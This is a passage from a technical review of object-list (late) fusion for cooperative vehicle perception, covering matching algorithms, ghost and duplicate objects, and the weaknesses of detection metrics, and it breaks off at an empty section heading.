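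Bertsekas (1988) describes an alternative that works like an auction. Each unmatched entry in one list bids for the entry in the other list with the lowest sum of distance and current price. The bidder raises the price by the gap to its next-best option plus a small increment ε, and takes the entry from any earlier holder. With ε = 0.1 m, the receiver's pedestrian at 2 m might bid first and win the sender's entry at 1.2 m for a price of 0.5 m. The receiver's pedestrian at 0 m then outbids it, because its only alternative is 3.2 m away. The price rises to 2.1 m, and the first bidder moves to the entry at 3.2 m, which corrects the mistake that greedy matching could not undo.

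*Optimal transport* (2020) describes how, without the increment, tied bidders can bid against each other forever without raising their bids. The increment can make the final total worse than the optimum by up to ε per entry, so programs repeat the auction with smaller and smaller values of ε. The method suits parallel processors because all unmatched entries can bid at once.

Non-maximum suppression (NMS), which Song and colleagues used in their pose-noise test, only deletes boxes that overlap a more confident one, without forming pairs. The pedestrians' 0.6 m boxes are at least 0.8 m apart, so NMS deletes none of them and the receiver ends up with four pedestrians.

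| Method | How the work grows for two lists of *n* entries | Pedestrians found (two are real) |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | *n*², plus sorting | 3 |
| Hungarian | *n*³ | 2 |
| Auction, with shrinking ε | *n*³ log(C/η), where C is the largest cost and η the accepted error | 2 |
| NMS | up to *n*² | 4 |

For lists of 50 entries, *n*³ is only 125,000, so speed is seldom a good reason to choose greedy matching for two lists.

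As in the pose-noise test, the most confident box may not be the most accurate. *Assemble the Puzzle* (2025), in which vehicles send box lists alongside neural-network features, notes that a confident box from one viewpoint can replace a box that several vehicles support. In *Towards Collaborative Joint Perception and Prediction*, Wan and colleagues used real data from V2X-Seq to merge boxes from a car and a roadside unit by NMS with an IoU threshold of 0.5. Compared with using the car's boxes alone, merging raised the share of other cars found from 52.3% to 93.2% among those labelled invisible to the car, but lowered it from 67.7% to 62.5% among those in full view. Misplaced roadside boxes probably replaced some of the car's more accurate ones. The visibility labels are evidently loose, since the car alone found about half of the "invisible" cars.

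### When one vehicle misses a pedestrian

If a parked van blocks the receiver's view of the pedestrian at 0 m, the receiver's list contains only the entry at 2 m. That entry is 0.8 m from the sender's entry for the first pedestrian and 1.2 m from its entry for the second, which is the true match. Greedy matching and optimal assignment both choose the first. If the receiver averages matched positions, it ends up with the right number of pedestrians but places them at 1.6 and 3.2 m instead of 0 and 2 m. Using this pair to correct the registration would move the sender's list another 0.8 m in the wrong direction.

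Miller (2020), in *Cooperative Perception for Pairs of Self-Driving Cars*, a master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, makes missed detections part of the cost. In this system, a car with radar and a camera follows a fully self-driving car with lidar and uses its object list. Let p₁ be the probability that the receiver misses an object and p₂ the probability that the sender does. A pair then costs

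−ln(1 − p₁) − ln(1 − p₂) − ln f₁ − ln f₂

where f₁ and f₂ are the probability densities of the two reported positions if the object is at the best combined estimate. An entry that only the receiver reports costs

−ln(1 − p₁) − ln p₂ − ln f₁

with f₁ now at its peak, because the estimate is simply the reported position. Subtracting the cost of two unmatched entries from the cost of the pair leaves

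d_M²/2 + ln p₁ + ln p₂

where d_M is the Mahalanobis distance. Pairing is therefore cheaper whenever d_M is less than √(−2 ln(p₁p₂)), so the miss rates set the gate. If each vehicle misses 10% of objects, the gate is 3.0 standard deviations. If each misses half, it narrows to 1.7, because an entry without a partner is then less surprising. The formula ignores how crowded the road is, although two detections 2 m apart are more likely to be the same object on an empty road than in a crowd.

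Constant miss rates don't resolve the van example, because either pairing leaves one of the sender's entries unmatched and adds the same penalty. If the difference between two positions has a standard deviation of 1 m, the wrong pairing is only about 1.5 times as likely as the right one, but a program that keeps only the best assignment discards this information.

Miller also tried a miss rate that depends on how much of an object a sensor can see:

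ln p = −αφ

Here φ is the angle the visible part of the object takes up in the sensor's view, and α is a constant. The reasoning is that a lidar misses an object only if the software misclassifies every point on it. If the software has a 50% chance of misclassifying each point, independently of the others, it misses a car with ten points about once in 1,000 times. If half the car is hidden, leaving five points, it misses the car about once in 32 times.

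This kind of model can correct the pairing in the example. Suppose the van blocks the receiver's view of everything below 1.5 m, so the receiver misses 90% of pedestrians there and 10% elsewhere. Without the terms that both pairings share, the right pairing scores 0.8 and the wrong one 2.6, where lower is better. The correction works only because the sender's entry, shifted to 1.2 m, is still behind the van.

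Whether an object is hidden depends on where the other objects are, which in turn depends on the matching. The cost of a pair is therefore not fixed in advance, so the Hungarian algorithm doesn't apply. Miller tried the possible matchings one by one, which is feasible only for a few vehicles. A receiver could instead work out the hidden areas from its own detections before matching, and accept errors where it has missed the vehicle that blocks the view.

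Miller's system also adds each vehicle's own reported position to its list, since the receiver usually sees the sender too. It compares the sender's list with the receiver's stored list from the same moment and only then predicts the objects' positions forward in time, so prediction errors don't affect the matching.

In a simulated highway test, the system matched 0.017% of measurements wrongly. The test was easy because the combined position noise was about 0.3 m, which put a car in the next lane about twelve standard deviations away. In another simulator, with real detection software, Miller scored the lists by MOTA, which here is one minus the ratio of missed and false objects to real ones. The following car alone scored 0.106, the leading car 0.129 and the fused list 0.208. The scores are all low because the real objects included vehicles that neither car could see. A failed match leaves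 a duplicate that counts as a false object, but the fused list still scored highest, so duplicates did not cancel the gain from sharing.

The visibility model scored 0.201, no better than using constant miss rates. Miller attributes this partly to the detectors, which seemed to miss vehicles at random. Tests with real cars on a track and a public road produced correct matches, but the road test has no error rate because most of the surrounding vehicles had no reference position.

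### Three or more vehicles

Matching the lists two at a time can produce contradictions. Vehicle A's first pedestrian may match a pedestrian in B's list, who may match one in C's list, who may match A's second pedestrian. The four entries can't all be the same person, since A lists two different people. To avoid this, a program has to choose whole groups at once. Five vehicles with eight objects each allow 59,048 groups, and twelve vehicles with 20 objects each allow about 7 × 10¹⁵.

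Finding the best set of groups is NP-hard for three or more lists, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only as a power of the problem's size. *Design, Evaluation and Analysis of Combinatorial Optimization Heuristic Algorithms* (2012) adds that, under the standard assumption that NP-hard problems have no fast solution, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a total within any fixed factor of the optimum. Programs therefore rely on approximate clustering. *Track-to-Track Association for Collective Perception based on Stochastic Optimization* (Wolf, Wolff and colleagues, 2025) compares such methods for a roadside unit that combines the lists of many cars.

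| Method | How it forms groups | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy without merging | Takes pairs in order of score and adds single entries to groups, but never joins two groups | Can split one object when four or more vehicles see it |
| Greedy with merging | Does the same, but also joins groups | Can join neighbouring objects that different vehicles saw |
| One list at a time | Adds each new list with the Hungarian algorithm | Depends on the order of the lists |
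| Lagrangian relaxation | Relaxes constraints until a two-list problem remains, solves it, restores the constraints and repeats | Needs a cost for every possible group |
| Stochastic optimisation | Starts with every entry alone, then makes random moves, splits and mergers, favouring likelier groupings | Can get stuck when nearly every vehicle sees every object |

Without the merging step, the method can report one object as two. Suppose vehicles A, B, C and D report the same car, and the two closest pairs of reports are A with B and C with D. The method then forms two groups of two and skips every remaining pair, so it leaves two cars. In a simulation with eight objects and five sensors, the error of the version without merging rose sharply once each sensor detected more than half of the objects.

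Wolf and colleagues also simulated a city intersection with about 124 cars and pedestrians, where 25%, 50% or 100% of the vehicles had sensors and a radio. Stochastic optimisation had the lowest error in every case when it assumed a 97% chance of detection near each sensor and 15% beyond its range. Greedy clustering with merging always had slightly higher error. When stochastic optimisation assumed the same detection probability everywhere, it did worse than greedy clustering with merging. At a large intersection, most senders are too far away to see a given pedestrian. Miller's two cars drove close together and saw much of the same traffic, which may be another reason why a more detailed miss model made no difference for them.

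The clustering also has to work with old data. Under the European sending rules, a parked car appears in messages only once a second, so the simulated roadside unit collected entries for a second and extrapolated them to the current time. This increased the average number of senders in the matching problem from 33 to 59 when every vehicle was connected. The error was still lower than when vehicles sent complete lists every 100 ms, because the radio channel lost fewer messages. The simulation gave each measurement independent noise, so the ranking is weak evidence for lists that a pose error has shifted as a whole.

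Greedy clustering did worse with plain distance than with a likelihood that accounts for the covariances. The gate also affected the results, and Wolf and colleagues think it can matter more than the choice of likelihood. Mohammadisarab and colleagues also use greedy clustering with merging and score pairs by plain distance, so a better score might reduce their association errors.

All these methods allow only one entry from each sender in a group. This rule prevents mistakes when people stand close together. If a sender lists two pedestrians 0.8 m apart, it has detected two people, and they should not be merged, however wide the gate is. But the rule also lets one wrong match block a right one. In the example with the van, the sender's entry at 1.2 m is matched to the receiver's pedestrian, so the entry at 3.2 m has to stay separate. *Fusion or Confusion?* traces ghost objects in its simulation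 to this kind of blocking.

The rule also assumes that each entry stands for one object. The European message allows one entry for a group of pedestrians, so a receiver that detects four people individually can match only one of them to that entry. Group entries therefore need a separate rule. A vehicle that changes its pseudonym within the one-second collection window looks like two senders, so the rule no longer prevents neighbouring objects it reported from being matched to each other.

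Greedy clustering with merging can also link entries into chains. With a gate of 1.5 m, four vehicles' entries at positions 0, 1, 2 and 3 m along a line can all end up in one group, although the first and last are 3 m apart. Lin and colleagues prevent this by requiring every pair of entries in a group to pass the gate. They split any group that breaks this rule or has two entries from one source. Their system adds further senders one at a time to the vehicle's matches, but they tested it with only one vehicle and one roadside unit, so the tests don't show how well this works with more senders.

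### Matching over time

A track is a running estimate of one object's position and motion, which a vehicle updates with each new detection. Comparing tracks instead of single detections adds information when neighbouring objects move differently. Suppose the pedestrian behind the van walks left at 1.4 m/s and the visible one walks right at the same speed. The wrong pair starts 0.8 m apart and is 2.2 m apart after half a second, while the true pair stays 1.2 m apart. If the program averages the distances from the two reports, the wrong pair averages 1.5 m, so the program chooses the true pair. The 2012 greedy method that Wolf and colleagues extended averaged distances over recent time steps in this way.

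If the two pedestrians walk side by side, the distances stay at 0.8 and 1.2 m, and the matcher selects the wrong pair every time because averaging does not remove the shared shift. The same applies to a queue of cars moving together.

Wan and colleagues used V2X-Seq to compare merging single boxes by NMS with matching tracks by the Hungarian algorithm and a 5 m gate. They scored tracking with AMOTA, which averages MOTA over many detection thresholds. They used a separate precision score for forecasts of car positions over the next three seconds. Higher is better for both scores.

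| Cars on V2X-Seq | Tracking (AMOTA, %) | Forecasting (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle alone | 58.3 | 4.9 |
| Roadside unit alone | 78.2 | 9.8 |
| Boxes merged by NMS | 73.7 | 10.3 |
| Tracks matched | 78.2 | 12.2 |

Matching tracks did better than merging boxes, but its tracking score only equalled the roadside unit's alone. Wan and colleagues caution that some gains over the roadside unit may be no larger than the variation between runs. Before they corrected the relative pose using co-visible objects, matching tracks scored only 72.5. The comparison changes the matching method and the gate along with the input, so it can't show how much of the gain comes from using tracks.

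Billington and colleagues provide weaker support. In one simulated intersection, they reduced the tracking error from 56.1 to 48.6 by matching tracks to the positions that other vehicles broadcast for themselves. The broadcasts alone had an error of 7.5, with no missed or false vehicles, so they were far better than a real object list would be.

A receiver can store which tracks match without reusing its old fused positions. Wolf and colleagues cite a 2006 result that fusing the latest tracks from scratch works better than maintaining a continuous fused track. A sender's track already includes its earlier measurements, so adding each update to a running estimate counts the same evidence repeatedly. For the same reason, Miller's program restarts each estimate from the leading car's newest message and adds only the follower's later measurements, spaced far enough apart that their errors are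 not strongly correlated.

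## Object counts: duplicates, ghosts and merged objects

Matching errors change how many objects the receiver has on its list. If the receiver starts with A entries, the sender with B, and the program accepts M matches between them, the fused list contains

F = A + B − M

objects, because each match turns two entries into one. If C of the objects are co-visible and neither vehicle reports anything false, the correct number is A + B − C. Suppose the program misses X of the true matches and accepts W false ones. It then accepts C − X + W matches in total, so

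F − correct number = X − W

Each failed true match adds an object and each false match removes one.

In case 1, on the straight road with the 1° heading error, the IoU gate of 0.5 rejected both true matches, so X is 2, W is 0, and two objects are counted as four. In case 2, the 3 m distance gate accepted the false match of P and Q, so W is 1 and two cars are counted as one.

The errors can also cancel in the total count. If both cases occur on one road, both vehicles see the pedestrian, only the receiver sees car P and only the sender sees car Q. With a gate of 0.5 m for pedestrians and 3 m for cars, the program rejects the pedestrian's true match at 0.87 m and accepts the false match of P and Q at 2.63 m. The fused list then has two pedestrians and one car. The total of three is correct, but one pedestrian is a ghost and one car is missing.

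The queue of five cars from the section on registration is a more extreme example. The program misses all five true matches and accepts four false ones. It therefore reports six cars, which is only one too many even though every match it made is wrong.

Detection errors also change the count. A false detection by one vehicle normally matches nothing from the other and stays on the list as a ghost, while an object that neither vehicle detects is missing from the list. A sender may also report the receiver as an object, which leaves a ghost car on top of the receiver unless the receiver's list includes its own position, as it does in Miller's system.

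With more senders, one object can produce several duplicates. If the reports of one car end up in three separate groups, the list contains that car three times. In the highway simulation by Mohammadisarab and colleagues, an average of 3.4 connected vehicles detect the same car, so one badly matched car could easily produce two duplicates.

### Ghosts on a simulated highway

That simulation comes from Miguel Hernández University in Elche, Spain. The same group worked with Toyota on *Fusion or Confusion?*, which uses the same highway and varies the share of connected vehicles. The road is 5 km long, with two lanes in each direction. Each vehicle has five sensors that take a measurement every 100 ms, have a range of 200 m and cannot see through other vehicles. Each sensor tracks its objects with its own Kalman filter. Ten times a second, connected vehicles broadcast everything they detect over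 a simulated radio channel that loses some messages. The receiver groups all the tracks by distance, using greedy matching with merging, and then fuses each group. The results are averages over more than 1,000 ten-second runs.

Both studies add random errors with a mean of zero. The table gives their standard deviations.

| Source of error | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Position from a sensor, object 50 m away | 0.05 m | 2.5 m |
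| Position from a sensor, object 100 m away | 0.10 m | 5.0 m |
| Satellite position of a sender | 0.5 m (only in *Fusion or Confusion?*) | 2 m |

At the high sensing noise level, with a standard deviation of 5 m in each direction, a single measurement puts a car 100 m away more than half a lane to the side of its true position about 73% of the time. Fadili and colleagues reviewed published results on nuScenes and reported position errors of 0.2 to 0.5 m for lidar detectors and sometimes more than 1 m for camera detectors. Real sensors should therefore fall between the two noise levels, with good lidars much closer to the low one.

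Awareness again allows a position error of up to 5 m, and each fused object can count for only one vehicle. The first study reports these figures with half of the vehicles connected:

| | Low sensing noise | High sensing noise |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness within 50 m, own sensors only | about 71% | 50% |
| Awareness with sharing | about 98% | about 75% |
| Extra objects per 50 m of distance, with all errors present | about 1 | about 4 |

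High noise lowers awareness even without sharing, because the receiver also makes mistakes when matching tracks from its own five sensors. Sharing still helped at both noise levels. Even with high noise, a receiver that used the messages was aware of more vehicles than one with perfect sensors and no messages.

Lost messages did little harm at short and medium range. At 500 m about 35% of messages arrived, but awareness fell by only about 8% because several senders usually report the same car. Adding the satellite error lowered awareness by about 3% more.

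The satellite error affects ghosts much more than awareness because a car counts as found if a report lands within 5 m of it. If the 2 m standard deviation applies in each direction, a report lands farther away than that only 4% of the time. Two reports of the same car from different senders have independent errors and are more than 3 m apart 57% of the time, so a program with a 3 m gate would reject more than half of these true matches. Each rejected match can leave one object that counts as the car and another that counts as a ghost.

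There are more ghosts than extra objects because some real vehicles are missing from the list. If the study's 50 m bands cover the road both ahead of and behind the receiver, each band holds about six vehicles at 60 vehicles per kilometre, and high noise raises the list from six objects to about ten. With awareness at 75%, only four or five of the ten correspond to real vehicles, which leaves five or six ghosts.

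*Fusion or Confusion?* counts ghosts directly, treating a fused object as a ghost if no real vehicle is left to pair with it or if its paired vehicle is more than 5 m away. The ghost rate is the number of ghosts divided by the number of real vehicles. An object 6 m from its paired vehicle therefore counts as a ghost, and the vehicle counts as missing.

When sensing noise and satellite error were both low, awareness out to 300 m exceeded 88% with only 30% of vehicles connected and 97% with half connected. With high sensing noise, it never rose above about 80%, even when every vehicle was connected. Raising the satellite error from 0.5 to 2 m reduced awareness by only about 2% but clearly increased the ghost rate at both levels of sensing noise. Connecting more vehicles added few ghosts on average when the sensors were accurate but many when they were noisy, especially if the satellite error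 was also high.

A larger share of connected vehicles also increased the position error for vehicles within 50 m that counted as found. With high noise from both sources, the median error was still under 2 m, but one vehicle in twenty was more than 4 m out of place.

### Why ghosts appear even with good data

The Toyota study found ghosts even with low sensing noise and a satellite positioning error of 0.5 m. They appeared only within range of the receiver's own sensors, mostly at short distances, where they matter most for driving. The paper attributes them to the rule that each object can combine only one track per source. If two tracks from one sender lie close together and the first merges with the receiver's own track of a car, the second has to stay on the list as a separate object.

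The two tracks may describe different cars, with a wrong match blocking the right one, as in the example with the van. Or the sender may have listed one car twice, and then the rule always produces a ghost. With a satellite error of 0.5 m, two senders' reports of the same car have a less than 2% chance of differing sideways by more than half a lane width, so wrong matches between lanes should be rare. Duplicates in the senders' own lists could therefore be the more important cause, since each sender also has to combine the tracks from five sensors.

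*Assemble the Puzzle* reports that CoSDH, a system that can share boxes, sends them without first removing overlapping ones. On V2X-Real, a dataset recorded with real vehicles and roadside units, this means about 40 boxes per vehicle, compared with about 12 once duplicates are removed. When the receiver adjusted each fused box using all the boxes that overlapped it, the near-copies from one viewpoint outweighed the fused box. AP@0.7 was 2.1 points lower than with CoSDH's own merging rule, and 3.8 points lower on a second dataset. Removing duplicates before sending avoids this problem and takes little computation.

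A receiver can keep the one-track-per-source rule and still avoid ghosts from cars that a sender listed twice. Before matching, it can check each sender's list for heavily overlapping boxes, which are almost certainly duplicates.

The two studies may understate the problem because they assume perfect alignment in time and include no pedestrians, who stand closer together than cars. The 5 m threshold can also hide errors. If the receiver lists P twice and no one has detected Q in the next lane, the scoring program can pair the duplicate of P with Q. Q then counts as found, and the duplicate is not counted as a ghost. However, a matcher that used the covariances in the messages would probably leave fewer ghosts than these simulations do.

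### Noise added to true boxes

Fadili and colleagues ran their test with noisy copies of true boxes on about 145,000 objects, including pedestrians, bicycles and barriers, from the 150 validation scenes of nuScenes. They made two copies of every box, one to represent a detector on the receiver and the other a detector at a random place in the scene. The position noise has a base level of 0.2, 0.5 or 1.0 m and grows by 1 cm per metre of distance. Heading and size are also noisy.

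The scoring program knows which real object each box came from. If the fused list contains several boxes for one object, the closest counts as correct and the others as false. The test contains no false detections, so a false box is nearly always a duplicate. If a fraction *f* of the objects appears twice, precision, the share of reported objects that are correct, is

precision = 1/(1 + f)

A precision of 50% means that every object appears twice, and 78% means that about 28% of them do.

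The table compares four methods. The first suppresses overlapping boxes, and the second, weighted box fusion, averages them. Both use an IoU gate of 0.5, or 0.3 at the highest noise level. The third matches boxes whose centres are within 3 m of each other, following the late fusion method of DAIR-V2X. The fourth, Fadili and colleagues' own, matches boxes by the combined score of position, size and heading and then fuses them with a Kalman filter.

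| Base position noise of the two sources | IoU suppression | Weighted box fusion | Centre distance | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m and 0.2 m | 100% | 57% | 98% | 99.5% |
| 0.5 m and 0.5 m | 50% | 51% | 93% | 99.9% |
| 1.0 m and 1.0 m | 50% | 54% | 78% | 100% |
| 0.2 m and 1.0 m | 59% | 59% | 87% | 100% |

Recall, the share of real objects the method finds, was at least 99% in every case, so suppression went from removing every duplicate to removing none.

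The 100% in the first row is hard to believe. Weighted box fusion uses the same IoU gate and already left about three quarters of the objects duplicated at that noise level. Two pedestrian boxes of equal size also fail an IoU gate of 0.5 once they are offset by 0.2 m, and the noise often moves them further than that. IoU matching had probably begun to fail at the lowest noise level.

The size noise makes the test harder for IoU than real detectors would. Its standard deviation is 20%, 50% or 100% of an object's true width and length. At 50%, one box can easily be 25% too large in both directions and the other 25% too small, which gives an IoU of 0.36 even if their centres coincide. Fadili and colleagues based the 20% and 50% levels on nuScenes scale errors of 0.22 to 0.61. But a scale error of 0.22 means that the detected and true boxes have an IoU of 0.78 once aligned, which would result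 from a box only 8% too small in each of its three dimensions. A detector with this error has much less size noise than the 20% in the test.

The results for centre distance are easier to check, and the gate fails there because it is too narrow for the noise. For an object 30 m from both sources at the highest noise level, each reported position has a standard deviation of 1.3 m in each direction. The two reports are then more than 3 m apart 26% of the time, close to the 28% of duplicates that the measured precision implies.

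As with CSBA-3D, near-perfect precision is weak evidence of correct matching here. Both sources detect every object, so a matcher that pairs everything produces the correct object count even when its pairs are wrong.

The position errors are better evidence that the matches were mostly right. At the lowest noise level, the average error fell from 0.72 m for one source to 0.51 m after fusion. Averaging two independent errors of equal size should divide the error by √2, which also gives 0.51 m. At the highest noise level, the error fell from 1.73 m to 1.29 m, slightly above the ideal 1.22 m. Wrong matches would have raised the fused errors. The method was also about as accurate with its own matching as when objects were matched by their true identities.

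Fadili and colleagues acknowledge that they left out systematic calibration errors and drifting positions, and that they assumed every object has the correct class. They also tried other noise distributions, including a heavy-tailed one, and report stable trends, but these errors were still independent from box to box. A common-mode error, which shifts the sender's whole list together, would affect the distance gate differently. With little other noise, a 2.5 m shift leaves most true matches inside a 3 m gate, while a 3.5 m shift pushes nearly all of them out. Precision would then fall from nearly 100% to about 50% within a metre of extra pose error.

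### Late fusion below a single vehicle on real roads

Sharing object lists made detection worse on one real dataset. For *UrbanIng-V2X*, Chandra Sekaran, Geisler and colleagues (2025) recorded data from two vehicles and up to three sensor poles at each of three intersections in Ingolstadt, Germany. They trained detectors on two of the intersections and tested them on the third. The scores are AP in per cent at an IoU of 0.3, and the last column averages the four classes.

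| | Cars and vans | Heavy vehicles | Pedestrians | Two-wheelers | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle alone | 49.1 | 19.2 | 2.0 | 18.0 | 22.1 |
| Late fusion | 28.7 | 9.8 | 1.9 | 16.7 | 14.3 |
| Early fusion | 46.1 | 26.8 | 6.0 | 24.1 | 25.8 |
| Best intermediate fusion | 52.7 | 34.1 | 7.1 | 23.7 | 29.4 |

At an IoU of 0.5, late fusion scored 11.1 and the vehicle alone 18.3. Poor satellite positioning is unlikely to explain the lower score, because the vehicles used RTK positioning accurate to about 1 cm. The sensors do not all scan an object at the same moment, but this shifts its measured position by an estimated 0.7 m at most.

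Chandra Sekaran and colleagues conclude that matching the vehicles' object lists is difficult. It probably explains part of the loss, but the pattern across classes does not fit it well. Small boxes are the hardest to match by overlap, yet two-wheelers lost only 7% of their score while cars and vans lost 42%. (Pedestrians scored almost nothing to begin with, so they had little to lose.)

False detections are another likely cause. The detectors worked poorly at the unfamiliar intersection. CoBEVT, the method tested on all the data splits, averaged 38.2 at an IoU of 0.5 with training on the same intersections and 24.2 without it. Each additional sender brings its own false detections, and late fusion keeps those that match no other detection. Early and intermediate fusion can weigh the evidence from all the sensors before reporting an object.

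The comparison may also favour the single vehicle. The benchmark counts only objects that the lidars of the "selected agents" hit at least five times. If the vehicle was the only selected agent in the test without sharing, it was scored on an easier set of objects than the late fusion system was.

Other real data show the opposite. In *Mixed Signals* (2025), a dataset with several kinds of lidar and natural timing and positioning errors, late fusion more than doubled each of the six detection scores that a vehicle achieved alone, raising the first from 0.17 to 0.59. That vehicle detected little by itself, so the other lists could add much more than in Ingolstadt.

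### Scores that hide duplicates

Many benchmarks measure position, size and heading errors only on correct detections, which rewards a method that fails to merge anything. If the list contains two boxes for one car, the scoring program uses the car's true position to pick the better box and ignores the other when computing these errors. A receiver on the road cannot make this choice because it does not know the true position.

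Fadili and colleagues show the effect with one accurate source and one very noisy one. They scored the same output twice, first on correct boxes only and then including the duplicates' errors.

| | Precision | Position error, correct boxes only | Position error, duplicates included | Heading error, correct boxes only | Heading error, duplicates included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IoU suppression | 59% | 0.72 m | 2.17 m | 3.1° | 12.0° |
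| Centre distance | 87% | 0.88 m | 1.33 m | 6.4° | 8.1° |
| Combined score | 100% | 0.66 m | 0.67 m | 4.4° | 4.4° |

On correct boxes only, IoU suppression has the lowest heading error of the three, equal to that of the accurate source alone, but it left about 70% of the objects duplicated.

The scores that include duplicates have the opposite bias. The printed formula averages over all the boxes in the list, but the program evidently adds up the errors of all the boxes that belong to one object. At the middle noise level, suppression keeps every box from both sources and has a position error of 2.20 m, exactly twice the 1.10 m of one source. An average over equally noisy boxes would have stayed at 1.10 m. The figures are useful as a combined penalty, but they do not mean that the boxes were twice as far off. The paper's claim of up to three times lower position errors rests partly on this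 double counting.

Average precision (AP) includes false detections, but their effect depends on the confidence the detector assigns them. To compute AP, a program sorts the boxes by confidence and records the precision each time a box matches another real object. It ignores any boxes below the last correct one. *Beyond mAP* (Jena, Zhornyak and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with ten real objects and ten predictions, one of which is false. AP is 0.81 if the false prediction has the highest confidence and 0.9 if it has the lowest, the same as it would be without that prediction.

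Duplicates can exploit this weakness on a large scale. Suppose a fused list contains ten cars correctly, plus a second, false box for each of them. Recall is 100% and precision is 50%, but AP depends on the order:

| Order by confidence | AP |
|---|---|
| The ten correct boxes, then the ten duplicates | 1.00 |
| Each duplicate directly after its correct box | 0.61 |
| Ten badly placed duplicates, then the ten correct boxes | 0.50 |

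A system that reports every car twice can thus have a perfect AP. *Probabilistic Object Detection* (2018) describes an intermediate case for photographs, in which each object has two detections and precision at the third object is 0.6 because the program has not yet reached the third duplicate. In late fusion, a ranking rule that puts the receiver's own confident boxes first, as *CoMET*'s does, can raise AP without removing any duplicates.

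The effect is large in image recognition, where detectors can output hundreds of uncertain guesses. Jena and colleagues compared two ways of removing duplicates in a system that outlines objects in photographs. The more permissive one added five correct detections and 286 false ones, and the false ones did not lower AP. A driving program has to ignore boxes below some confidence level, so AP is a poor guide to how many ghosts it will face.

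Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Autonomous Vehicle Meets V2X Cooperative Perception*, found the same gap in vehicle data. On OPV2V, which has about 20 labelled vehicles per frame, early and late fusion of lidar data both had an AP of 0.96 at an IoU of 0.5, but late fusion added 1.1 extra objects per frame and early fusion added none. With cameras, late fusion had the highest AP, 0.73 against 0.49 to 0.60 for four intermediate fusion systems, but it also added the most extra objects, 2.5 per frame against 0.1 to 0.6.

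Even these counts leave out some duplicates, because Guo and colleagues count a box as extra only if it touches no real object and no box that the receiver reported by itself. They count a duplicate that partly overlaps the real car as a localisation error.

Jena and colleagues propose a score for duplicates that needs no true boxes. It links overlapping predictions of the same class and sums the strength of the links, weighted by confidence. A receiver could compute a similar score while driving, but it would miss the duplicate pedestrian in case 1 because the two boxes are 0.87 m apart and do not overlap.

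Tracking researchers have a measure that penalises missing and extra objects separately. Rahmathullah, García-Fernández and Svensson (2016), in *Generalized optimal sub-pattern assignment metric*, call it GOSPA. In its simplest form it is

sum of the position errors of correctly paired objects + (c/2) × (missed objects + false objects)

where *c* is the largest distance at which an object may still be paired. The program chooses the pairs that make the total smallest. An older measure, OSPA, gives the same score to a list with one ghost and a list with ten when the road is empty. It also gives the same score to a list that misses one object and a list that misses the object and adds a ghost elsewhere.

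Wolf and colleagues used GOSPA with *c* = 10 m, so each missed or false object adds 5 m to the error. In case 1, with an IoU gate, the two duplicates add 10 m. In case 2, if the receiver averages P and Q, the merged car is 1.3 m from P, and Q is missed, so the error is 6.3 m. On the road that combines the cases, the error is 11.3 m even though the total of three objects was correct.

GOSPA penalizes a car that disappeared in a false match the same as a car that nobody detected, and a duplicate the same as a false detection. So a developer deciding whether to fix the matching or the detectors needs to know which entries went into each fused object. Simulators can record this, and so can tests like that of Fadili and colleagues, where every noisy box keeps the identity of the object it came from.

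## Fused positions: averaging, shared errors and false confidence

Once a program accepts a match, it must combine the object's two positions into one. It must also estimate how uncertain the combined position is, because the next round of matching and the driving software both depend on that estimate.

### Keeping one box or averaging two

The simplest method keeps the box with the higher confidence and deletes the other, as non-maximum suppression does. The result is only as accurate as the box it keeps, and the pose-noise test showed that the more confident box can be the less accurate one.

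Weighted averaging uses both positions. Some programs use the confidence scores as weights, which has the same flaw. Suppose the receiver locates a car with a standard deviation of 0.2 m and a confidence of 0.9, and the sender locates it with a standard deviation of 1.0 m and a confidence of 0.8. The average gives the sender 47% of the weight and has a standard deviation of 0.48 m, more than twice the receiver's own.

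Weights based on uncertainty avoid this. If the errors of the two positions x₁ and x₂ are independent and have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the most accurate weighted average is

x = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

and its own standard deviation σ follows from

1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²

The sender now gets 4% of the weight, and the result has a standard deviation of 0.196 m, slightly better than the receiver alone. With full covariance matrices C₁ and C₂, both in the receiver's coordinates, the formulas become

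C⁻¹ = C₁⁻¹ + C₂⁻¹

x = C (C₁⁻¹x₁ + C₂⁻¹x₂)

The covariance matrices matter most when two vehicles look at an object from different directions, because a camera measures direction well but distance badly. If two cameras each locate a pedestrian with a standard deviation of 0.2 m across the line of sight and 1.0 m along it, and their lines of sight cross at a right angle, the fused position has a standard deviation of 0.20 m in both directions. In *CoCam4D*, Pahari, Das and colleagues (2026) use this effect in a camera-only system that sends about 35 bytes per object, including a covariance. The variance of a camera's distance estimate grows with the fourth power of distance, so a car twice as far from the object gets a sixteenth of the weight along its line of sight. They report that five cooperating cars with cameras perform about as well as one car with lidar. Their fusion adds the inverse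 covariances, which is correct only if the vehicles' errors are independent.

A Kalman filter does the same calculation step by step. It treats the received position as a measurement that corrects the receiver's current estimate:

K = C₁ (C₁ + C₂)⁻¹

x = x₁ + K (x₂ − x₁)

C = (I − K) C₁

For a single pair of positions, the filter gives the same result as the weighted average. It also stores velocity, so it can predict the object's motion between messages and handle late ones. When a measurement arrives late, the filter in *Evaluation of an Uncertainty-Aware Late Fusion Algorithm* returns to a stored state from the time the measurement was taken, applies the update and predicts forward to the present.

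### When a second report makes the first one worse

A second report with independent errors improves the receiver's position estimate only if the receiver gives it less than twice the ideal weight. In the car example the ideal weight is 3.8%, so any weight above 7.7% makes the fused position less accurate than the receiver's own. An equal-weight average helps only if the sender's standard deviation is less than 1.73 times the receiver's.

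A receiver that weights by uncertainty can also exceed the limit if the sender understates its error. The fused position is never worse on average than the receiver's own as long as the sender's real standard deviation is at most 1.4 times the stated one. If the receiver's own standard deviation is 0.20 m and the sender states 0.2 m when the truth is 1.0 m, the receiver weights both positions equally and the fused standard deviation is 0.51 m.

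This may partly explain why position errors grew with the share of connected vehicles in *Fusion or Confusion?*. Another likely reason is that the added vehicles reported cars the receiver could not see, so the average error then included these less accurate positions.

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends that a receiver estimate the relative pose with its own small filter and use that pose's uncertainty in the fusion weights. C₂ then includes the registration uncertainty T, as the gate did in the section on scoring.

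### A car on the lane line

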